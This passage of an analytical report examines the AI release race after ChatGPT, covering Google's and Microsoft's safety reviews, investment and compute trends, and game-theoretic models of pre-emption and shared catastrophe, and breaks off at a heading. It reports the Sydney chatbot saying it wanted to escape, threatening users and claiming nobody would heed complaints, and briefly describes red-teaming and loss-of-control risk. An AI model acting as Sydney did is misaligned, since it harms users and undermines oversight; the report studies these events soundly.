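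Without both versions of the document, outsiders can't tell whether Gennai understated the risks, but in her explanation she defends removing the recommendation more than she denies it. Referring the decision to senior leaders fits Google's written process, because the company planned to put the same technology into search and other products. Removing the reviewers' conclusion is harder to reconcile with that process, in which reviewers ordinarily decide whether a project goes ahead. If the senior leaders received only a list of risks, they may not have known that both reviewers would have stopped the launch. The label "experiment" warned the public to expect mistakes and, by Gennai's account, was also the reason the reviewers had no say.

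### Microsoft's earlier warnings

In about May 2022, well before ChatGPT launched, Microsoft's ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society.

Microsoft did test Bing's chatbot at length. *The new Bing* (Microsoft, 2023) describes "red teaming" of GPT-4 that began in the late summer of 2022, in which experts from Microsoft and OpenAI tried to draw harmful answers from the model while it had no added safeguards. A second team later did the same for the chatbot. Microsoft also built an automated test in which one program posed as a user and steered conversations towards harmful subjects. GPT-4 then labelled the results, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched those of human readers.

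Microsoft also had a joint body with OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board, for reviewing powerful models before release. Microsoft said in a 2023 policy statement that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for GPT-4. But according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Both statements could be true if the board reviewed the model for its main release but not for the Indian test. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and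 strange replies.

Meanwhile, Microsoft was shrinking one of the teams responsible for anticipating such problems. Its ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. In audio obtained for Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the executive John Montgomery explained to the team that pressure from Satya Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to put OpenAI's models into customers' hands was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. The remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team until 6 March 2023, when Montgomery told them that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

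Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Former members of the eliminated team suggested that headcount was the wrong measure, because product designers often did not know how to apply the office's principles and the team had shown them how. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not enforce its guidelines consistently.

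The October cut came a month or more before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it. Nadella had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since the summer. Competition was still a motive, since Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Microsoft's language became blunter after ChatGPT's success. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, an executive at the company, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about "things that can be fixed later".

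### Sydney

A week after the launch, Fortune reported that Bing's chatbot had misstated a clothing company's operating margin and credited facts to websites that did not contain them. Then Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. The chatbot also insulted and threatened other users.

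On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of a question and a reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that long sessions could confuse the model and that most people found their answer within five turns. Within days, the company felt confident enough to bring the chatbot to phones, according to Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023). Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported that Microsoft had doubled the daily limit to 100 turns by 24 February.

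Scott told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be right, but a user in India had already reported it on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes the user's complaint that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had said nobody would listen to a report of its behaviour. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble the later ones.

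The chatbot's prediction was nearly correct. Semafor reported that a customer service representative on the forum did not understand the complaint. In February the executive Mikhail Parakhin said that a year of testing in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. This was an ordinary failure to pass on complaints, and it began before the race. Haste may have made it worse, since Microsoft had only eleven weeks between the forum post and the launch to find the complaint.

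### A lower bar or a shorter queue

Google and Microsoft could have sped up safety review without loosening their standards by adding staff or using better tools, while keeping their pass marks and their reviewers' power to say no. A company loosens its standard when it lowers the pass marks, moves the decision away from the reviewers, or covers known faults with a disclaimer.

The best test would be to put one product through both the old process and the new one. Google came fairly close when it refused Meena and later approved Bard, but it had three years in between to improve its safeguards, so the comparison is only suggestive. Gennai's remark about fairness is stronger evidence because it included both the old standard and a lower one. The remark and the handling of the Bard evaluation are together good evidence that Google accepted risks in March 2023 that it would have refused a year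 earlier.

The Green Lane alone would not show this, because some of the delay it was meant to cut was probably waste. One former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had so much trouble getting access to the company's best models that they tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw positive changes after the "code red". Some staff thought the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A lower pass mark for a small release can also be sensible, because fewer people encounter the faults and the company learns from them, provided the mark rises again as more people get access.

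The case is weaker for Microsoft. It developed new tests for Bing and limited access with a waiting list, but it also broke up a team that helped put its rules into practice. The clearest sign of a loosened standard would be the bypassing of the safety board, if The New Yorker's account is right, but that happened before ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft was already in a hurry by then, while ChatGPT seems to have changed how Google made its decisions.

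Most of the witnesses were employees who had lost an argument inside their company, and many were anonymous. But recordings and documents support them on the main points, and the companies mostly dispute the interpretation. The harm that followed was largely false or strange text. None of these reports describes anyone injured after taking Bard's advice on flying or diving, so Google's leaders may have been right that a limited release was tolerable. Even if they were, the reviewers' recommendation was still rejected because of the race.

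The reviewers warned about false information, harassment, emotional dependence and damage to public debate. None of their known warnings was about how a launch would affect safety review at a rival company. Yet the AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Mollman quoted, thought that Microsoft's launch had forced Google to abandon its own caution.

### Google's reviews after Bard

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) stated that the company reviewed all generative AI projects and had more than doubled its reviews that year, to over 500. In April, employees had told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, so either the practice changed during the year or Google and the employees meant different things by "review". The total reveals little about how strict the reviews were, but they did change some products. After tests showed that people might mistake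 Bard for a human, Google restricted the chatbot's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be a person.

In January 2024 Gennai left her post, and Google split up her group of about 30 people and moved 90% of them to the department that fights abuse of its services. A spokesman told Dave that this would strengthen the work. Reviews of the most advanced models, such as Gemini, went to a council inside Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds them. The council's members probably understand the models better than Gennai's group did, but they also work for the organisation that wants to release them.

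## How much of the race ChatGPT caused

People who say that ChatGPT started the AI race may mean that it changed when rivals released their chatbots, that it drew more money and computing power into AI, or that it made AI systems improve faster. There is good evidence that it changed release dates, mixed evidence that it drew in more money, and little evidence that it sped up improvement.

### Release dates

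ChatGPT almost certainly changed Google's schedule, given the orders and reassignments there. The speed of the imitators is harder to interpret, because Google, Anthropic and Microsoft could react that quickly only by using technology they already had. If so many companies were nearly ready, one of them would probably have launched a chatbot soon even without ChatGPT.

Estimating how long that would have taken means asking what would have happened if the launch had come later or not at all. If OpenAI had waited and released its chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, the public would have got a chatbot three and a half to four months later than it did. This is the best single estimate, though the March date was never firm and could easily have slipped.

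The gap could also have been shorter, since Microsoft unveiled the new Bing 69 days after ChatGPT's release. But Bing had a waiting list, and ChatGPT's success may have led Microsoft to launch it sooner, so the gap could not have been much less than two months.

A much longer delay would have required several companies to hold back at once. Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first. By Sundar Pichai's longer estimate, Google would have launched at the end of August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT. Google had already kept LaMDA from the general public for a year and a half, and might have waited longer than that estimate. But the popularity of image generators in 2022 had shown that people wanted generative AI tools, and OpenAI and Microsoft both had products on the way.

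A reasonable range is therefore two to nine months, with about four the most likely. A later first launch would also have delayed some rivals' releases. Anthropic released Claude 104 days after ChatGPT, and the same gap after a March launch would have put Claude's release in late June or July 2023.

### Money

Funding for generative AI companies grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to the *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the figure for 2025 at $170.9 billion, more than three times that of 2024. These totals leave out what large technology companies spend on themselves, so the last column of the table adds capital spending, mostly on data centres and equipment, by "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres. Those figures come from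 Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Private investment in generative AI ($bn) | Private investment in all AI ($bn) | Hyperscalers' capital spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 3 | 113.0 | 159 |
| 2023 | 25.2 | 104.3 | 154 |
| 2024 | Less than 57 | 151.5 | 241 |
| 2025 | 170.9 | 344.7 | 416 |

ChatGPT probably caused much of the jump in generative AI funding in 2023. Image generators were already popular in the summer of 2022, yet the whole field raised only about $3 billion that year. Some deals they inspired may have closed in 2023, but those deals are unlikely to account for most of the $22 billion rise.

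A large part of the 2023 total came from Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* listed among the year's most significant. The two companies had been negotiating the deal before ChatGPT came out. Without it, generative AI companies would still have raised about $15 billion, five times as much as in 2022. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) warns that single deals can cause spikes in these figures, and that interest rates and investors' mood also affect them.

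Private investment in AI as a whole fell in 2023 for the second year in a row, after peaking at $145.4 billion in 2021. Excluding generative AI, it fell from about $110 billion to about $79 billion. In the first year after ChatGPT, then, investors seem to have moved money within AI more than they added to it. Ray Perrault, a co-director of the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum that private investment in start-ups had dropped generally in 2022, so a comparison that begins in that year starts from a low point.

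The large technology companies did not raise their capital spending in 2023 either. It rose by 56% in 2024 and by 73% in 2025. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found growth of 70% a year since GPT-4's release. Its total for 2025 was somewhat higher because it also counted some leases. A delayed response to ChatGPT is plausible, because a company can't plan and build a data centre in a few months. But by 2024 these companies had also seen GPT-4, a growing number of paying customers and one another's budgets. ChatGPT was probably one cause of the increase, but nobody can say how large its share was.

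Sales of AI chips rose sooner. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing capacity that chip companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI linked the surge to the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to the H100, a new chip from Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used in AI. Nvidia would have sold the H100 anyway, though probably not so many so quickly. Not all of this capacity went to the companies racing to build the best models. In another article, Epoch AI credited OpenAI with launching the "compute boom", but estimated that the company used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

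### Training compute and the pace of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model, and it is one of the best predictors of what the model can do. There is little sign that training compute has grown faster since 2022, as it should have if ChatGPT had made companies scale up their models faster. Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. For AI models in general, it found that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

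In an earlier analysis of models up to May 2024, Epoch AI tested whether the old trend would have predicted the new models. It projected growth in training compute of four or five times a year from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3×10²³ operations and released in May 2020.

| Model | Release | Projected at 4× a year | Projected at 5× a year | Estimated actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
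| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1×10²⁵ | 3×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4×10²⁵ | 8×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |

OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4 before ChatGPT's launch, so GPT-4 can't show an effect of ChatGPT. Gemini Ultra is a better test because Google released it a year after the "code red", and it also falls within the range expected from the earlier trend. Epoch AI looked specifically for an acceleration at Google and found no decisive evidence of one.

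The figures are evidence against a dramatic acceleration, but this test could easily miss a modest one of the expected size. At fivefold growth a year, shifting the whole trend four months earlier would make the largest model at any given date only about 1.7 times as big, which is less than the twofold difference between the two projections for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, but with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

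Keeping training compute growing at a steady rate also takes more and more money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate of about $79 million for the compute behind GPT-4. Three years of growth at Epoch AI's rate would take that to about $3.4 billion. Without a popular product, companies might not have spent so much, and the trend might have slowed. If so, ChatGPT's main effect on training compute was to keep it growing at the old rate, which would not show up in a comparison of growth before and after 2022.

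Epoch AI also combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster rise began when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, 22 months after ChatGPT. These models use a new technique, working through a problem at length before they answer. Money that ChatGPT attracted may have helped to pay for the research, but so much else happened in between that little of the speedup can be credited directly to the launch.

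The evidence of an effect is better at Google. The company merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined laboratory, explained to Fortune's editor-in-chief that even Google lacked the computing power for two separate frontier projects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reported that Hassabis acknowledged that the period after ChatGPT's release was a wake-up call. The merger produced Gemini, so ChatGPT probably helped Google build a stronger model sooner. But Google also moved researchers onto products during the "code red", which may have slowed other work.

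### What a few months could change

If ChatGPT only brought the race forward by four months, the world lost four months of preparation. Its effect would be larger if the way the race began also shaped what came after. OpenAI's hasty research preview succeeded, and Google then launched Bard in much the same way, as an experiment. An assistant built on GPT-4 and released in March would have come after more than six months of testing, and might have set a more careful example. But it might also have alarmed Google more, since it would have been a much stronger product.

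Early spending can also lead to later spending. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so a company that commits to one is still spending on it the following year, and its rivals may raise their own budgets to match.

The best evidence of a lasting effect would be in the companies' internal records. Budgets and hiring plans from before November 2022 would show how much they had meant to spend anyway. Records of safety reviews would show whether standards that fell in early 2023 rose again once the deadlines had passed. In public data, a lasting effect would appear as a gap that widened over time, because a launch that only shifted the timeline by four months should leave a constant four-month gap. Capital spending did speed up in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the exact date of the first launch mattered, because so many other causes were at work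 that year.

### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and science. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1-preview. Investors took this as a sign that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia's shares lost 17% between 24 and 27 January, as Taboga recounted.

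OpenAI reacted to DeepSeek much as Google had reacted to ChatGPT. Sam Altman later confirmed that the company had declared a "code red". In August 2025 it released its own open-weight models, which Taboga saw as partly a response to the Chinese competition. He included Google's open-weight Gemma models in that response, but Google had started that series in 2024, before R1.

Spending on AI kept rising despite fears that it would fall. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Amazon had budgeted $105 billion of capital spending for 2025, up 35%, and that Alphabet planned $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce overall spending. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. R1 does not seem to have caused this growth, which was already under way.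 It more clearly made rivals compete on price and openness as well as ability.

### November and December 2025

Four leading developers released new models within two weeks in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Nobody trains such a model in a week, so each model can't have been built in response to the release before it. The dates alone don't show whether the companies timed their releases around one another or finished at about the same time.

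OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 is better documented. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo on 1 December, calling it "a critical time for ChatGPT". OpenAI still had more than 800 million weekly users, but Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that the effort was to last eight weeks and that OpenAI postponed advertising, an expansion of its shopping features and some work on agents to improve ChatGPT and its models. OpenAI was thus delaying new sources of revenue, whereas Google had responded in 2022 by moving people towards products.

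OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Sun (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that the company had brought the planned release forward from later in the month to the 9th. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the "code red" was the reason for the date. She told reporters that the model had been in the works for many months and that the "code red" had helped with its release (Fortune, 2025). Even if The Verge was right, the "code red" brought a nearly finished model forward by a week or two. In 2022 OpenAI had brought its chatbot forward by months, but by 2025 the leading companies were releasing models so often that they had much less room to bring a release forward.

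Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI would probably declare a "code red" once or twice a year "for a long time" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*). He compared a competitive threat to a pandemic, in which early action matters much more than later action. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely followed index. Some commentators suspect that American companies hold back finished models so they can respond quickly to competitors' releases. Taboga thought the sequence was consistent with that, but found no public evidence for it.

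The repeated alarms show that the incentive to hurry outlasts any one trigger. They also make it more likely that another chatbot would have started a similar rush in 2023 if ChatGPT had not. But a company that makes its rivals hurry is still responsible for the months they lose, even if another company would have done the same later, so the alarms don't show that ChatGPT's launch was harmless. The later episodes also weren't independent of the first. Gemini 3 came from the laboratory Google formed through a merger after ChatGPT's release, and the users OpenAI was trying to keep in December 2025 were ChatGPT users.

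## Why one company's launch makes others launch sooner

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each rushed out a product between 2022 and 2025, at least partly because of a rival. Economists have a general explanation for such rushes, which applies when every firm gains by waiting, because its product keeps improving, but also gains by launching before the others. The wish to be first can then lead firms to launch so early that they lose much of the benefit of waiting, even though all of them would have preferred a slower pace.

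Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If both plan to adopt on the same late date, either can do better by adopting just before the other. The other can then plan to go earlier still, and the date keeps getting earlier until going first is no more profitable than going second. Pre-emption therefore leaves both firms with the same profit. If the gain from going first is small enough, however, both firms can wait and adopt late, which is the best outcome for them.

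*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and each has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about one another. What happened at OpenAI in November 2022 fits that result, since Altman might have kept to his plan for GPT-4 if he hadn't heard the rumour that Anthropic had a chatbot.

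### A worked example with two firms

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applied pre-emption to the release of AI models. Two firms start work at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × its share of the market.

The first factor makes later money worth less, at a discount rate r. The second is the value to customers of a product of quality q, and quality rises with development time. The third is market share, which depends on the order of release. In Qi's numerical example, quality is q(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Value equals quality, and r is 0.1. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%, but if they release together, each gets half.

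A firm with no rival would wait as long as quality's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. That growth rate is e^(−t)/(1 − e^(−t)), which falls to the discount rate of 0.1 when e^(−t) = 1/11, or t = ln 11 ≈ 2.40. Quality has reached 0.91 by then. If one unit of time is a year, the firm releases after about 29 months.

A firm that has already lost the race gets a 30% share whatever it does, so it also releases at 2.40 and earns about 0.215. The table compares this with the other choices.

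| Release time | Quality | Payoff from releasing first | Payoff if both release then | Payoff from letting the rival go first, then releasing at 2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

If both firms waited until time 2.40, each would earn 0.36. But a firm that released a moment before the other would earn 0.50. Its rival can foresee this and plan to release earlier, which gives the first firm the same reason to release before that date. At 1.00, the firm that goes first still earns almost twice as much as the one that goes second. The two earn the same at about 0.38, and before that a firm would rather let its rival go first. The first release therefore comes at 0.38, less than five months into the work if the unit is a year, with a product about a third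 as good as the one a lone firm would have sold.

When both firms hurry, each ends up with about 0.21, when it could have had 0.36 if both had waited. Neither can get the better outcome by waiting alone, because its rival would then launch first. The fear that a rival will launch first is enough to make a firm hurry. OpenAI brought its launch forward because of a chatbot that Anthropic had no plans to release, and in this game that would have been the right choice unless OpenAI could be sure of Anthropic's intentions.

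### Who releases at 0.38

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs. If both release then, they split the market and earn about 0.153 each, while either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. So one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) show in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* that two firms also never move together in a similar investment game.

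The correction matters because Qi treats the cluster of model releases in November 2025 as a striking confirmation of the theory, but the two-firm game predicts a long gap between launches. Pre-emption can produce clusters when there are three or more firms. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler explain that the race to be second may become so intense that the second firm moves early. The first firm would then gain only a short period alone in the market by moving even earlier, and if that period isn't worth much, the first two firms move at the same moment.

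This also complicates Qi's claim that more competitors always mean earlier releases. In Qi's version with several firms, the latecomers split what is left of the market equally, so each extra rival makes losing the race worse. With three firms, the first release moves earlier, from 0.38 to about 0.17. But because the latecomers' shares don't depend on their order, no firm races to be second. If the shares did depend on order, the pressure to be first could weaken.

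### Standards, taxes and promises

To compare policies, Qi adds a measure of harm, (1 − q)², which is large for a poor product and falls to zero as quality, q, approaches 1. Subtracting this harm from the value of the products gives a best release date for society of 2.64, only a little later than the lone firm's 2.40. In this example, society therefore loses far more from the rush to be first than from firms ignoring harm.

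A minimum standard works well if a regulator sets it high enough. Requiring a quality of 0.93 prevents both firms from releasing until time 2.64. Each would otherwise have released earlier, so both release as soon as the standard allows.

A weaker standard is riskier than Qi suggests. Qi argues that any standard between the quality firms would choose and the ideal one is better than none. Suppose a regulator requires a quality of 0.48, which the firms reach at time 0.65. Half the market is then worth about 0.22 to each firm, slightly more than waiting, so both release as soon as they qualify, while their products are still poor. Without the standard, one firm would have released a worse product at 0.38, but the other would have waited until 2.40. The standard therefore lowers society's net benefit, on Qi's own measure, from about 0.06 to about −0.06.

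Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm each product does. This tax moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, which closes 54% of the gap in net benefit between no policy and the ideal. The percentage still holds after correcting for the firm that waits. The tax makes a poor product less profitable, but the first firm still gets 70% of the market, so firms still race to launch first.

Binding promises from both firms could work nearly as well as a standard. A joint promise to wait until 2.40 would give each firm 0.36. Without a way to detect or punish a breach, either firm could break its promise and get 0.50 instead, and Qi finds that such promises change nothing. Anthropic's unannounced restraint in 2022 could not work like a joint promise because OpenAI had promised nothing in return.

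### Would a waiting period backfire?

Some proposed AI laws would make companies wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Qi argues that this would lower quality. In Qi's version of the rule, a firm announces that its model is ready, stops improving it, and waits for a period Δ. According to Qi, firms would finish exactly Δ earlier to keep the same release date, so the public would get a worse product on that date.

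The payoffs in the paper give no reason for this. A firm that finishes at time a and releases at a + Δ earns

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a) × its share = e^(−rΔ) × [e^(−ra) × q(a) × its share].

The part in square brackets is what the firm would have earned without the rule. The factor e^(−rΔ) reduces every payoff by the same percentage, whether the firm goes first or second, so it cancels when the firm compares them. Qi divides this factor out in the proof but still asserts the earlier date.

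If the waiting period were 0.19, half of 0.38, a firm would still do better to work until 0.38 and release at 0.57. On Qi's account it would finish at 0.19, but going first with such a poor product would earn it about 0.12, while letting its rival go first would earn it about 0.21. The rule therefore delays the same product, which is a loss if the product is useful but helps if somebody uses the time to find faults or prepare for the release. As Qi notes, quality would improve if firms could keep working on the model while they waited.

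A waiting period could backfire if firms had a fixed date to meet. Suppose schools choose their software every August, and a chatbot that isn't on sale by then can't be chosen until the next year. A firm facing a three-month wait must finish its model by May, so the version it sells in August has had three months less development.

The wait itself could also enlarge the leader's advantage, for example if the firm that announces first can sign up customers while its rival is still working. If that raised the first firm's share from 70% to 80%, it would finish at about 0.20 instead of 0.38. Either assumption may be true in some markets, but Qi's stated game includes neither, so the paper doesn't establish a general case against waiting periods.

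### The harm a launch does through a rival

Qi's measure of harm depends only on the quality of a firm's own product, so it counts model hazard but leaves out ecosystem effects. By that measure, a well-tested chatbot is nearly harmless, even if its release leads a competitor to rush out a bad one.

The game also doesn't explain why Google hurried after ChatGPT was out. In the game, once one firm has released, the other has already lost the race and can take its time until 2.40. Fear of a rival's launch therefore explains OpenAI's hurry in November 2022 but not Google's afterward. To explain Google's, the game would have to make the second firm worse off as it falls further behind.

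One simple way to add this is to let the second firm's share shrink the longer it stays out of the market, as people get used to the first product. If the share shrinks at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, the second firm effectively discounts the future at 0.6 instead of 0.1. Its best release date moves from ln(1.1/0.1) ≈ 2.40 to ln(1.6/0.6) ≈ 0.98. Its product's quality falls from 0.91 to 0.62, and the harm it does rises from 0.008 to 0.14.

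The harm of the first firm's launch should include that increase:

harm of a launch = harm from the firm's own product + (harm from the rival's product with the launch − harm from the rival's product without it).

The part in brackets comes to about 0.13, which is 16 times the harm of a product that a lone firm would release at 2.40. It would be the same even if the first firm's product were flawless. These numbers depend on an invented rate of 0.5, but the part in brackets is above zero whenever a launch makes a rival release something less tested.

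A firm has no reason to count the harm from a rival's rushed launch, because that harm doesn't affect its own payoff. Its revenue depends on its product's quality and launch date and on its market share. The rival's customers suffer the rival's errors and complain to the rival. Qi's tax wouldn't fix this either. The rival would hurry less because it would pay for the harm its own product did, but the first firm would pay nothing for making the rival hurry.

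The first firm may even benefit when its rival makes a mistake. Bard's error about the telescope was probably good news for Microsoft, which had wanted to pressure Google into responding.

In practice, the size of the bracket depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. If a third company was about to launch and would have provoked the same response, the first launch only brings the harm forward by the time between the two launches. For ChatGPT, that gap is probably the two to nine months estimated in the previous section.

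### When all the firms share a catastrophe

In Qi's game, the firms don't suffer from the harm they do. But the worst catastrophes discussed in AI safety, such as losing control of a very capable system, would ruin the companies along with everyone else, so one might expect the companies to be careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, which makes every later model less dangerous, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins the outcome for all three. But a lab that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

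Two forces make the labs go faster than would be best for them as a group. The first is the contest for the prize, in which a lab can improve its odds only by worsening the others'. The second, which Gan calls the "hazard externality", is that a lab that speeds up adds to a danger all three share but counts only its own third of the loss. The table gives the results with both forces, with each one alone, and under a common rule that sets the same speed for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

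| Forces at work | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each force is fairly weak alone, but together they produce a very fast race. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives its gains from speed, including its chance at the prize, three times as much relative weight.

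It is hard to say how much of the race the contest explains, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. The contest is a major cause in every case, but not always the larger of the two.

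Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are inputs to the model rather than findings. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race at that speed. A lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers its measure of total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of those points, and the contest must account for the other 7.5. The model produces the 69 months, but that figure depends on the same inputs.

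One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In Gan's baseline, a slight slowdown by one lab does not change the others' best speed. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%.

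In Gan's model, if every lab published every finding immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger for all by the same amount. But real labs publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

A race isn't inevitable, even without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and firms that are level with each other hold back out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, they may race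 or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

This may explain why self-interest didn't stop the race in 2022. A chatbot that invented facts could embarrass its maker, but it was very unlikely to ruin both OpenAI and Google, so the companies were in the low-risk case. More dangerous models might give them a stronger reason to hold back, if their leaders believe the danger is real.

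Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that stops holding back can build a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. But in their model each team decides only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that can see its rival's progress can slow down without fearing that it has already been beaten. OpenAI hurried because it heard that Anthropic had a chatbot. Hearing that Anthropic was holding the chatbot back might have had the opposite effect, but only if OpenAI had also expected to know when Anthropic stopped doing so.

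### People playing the race

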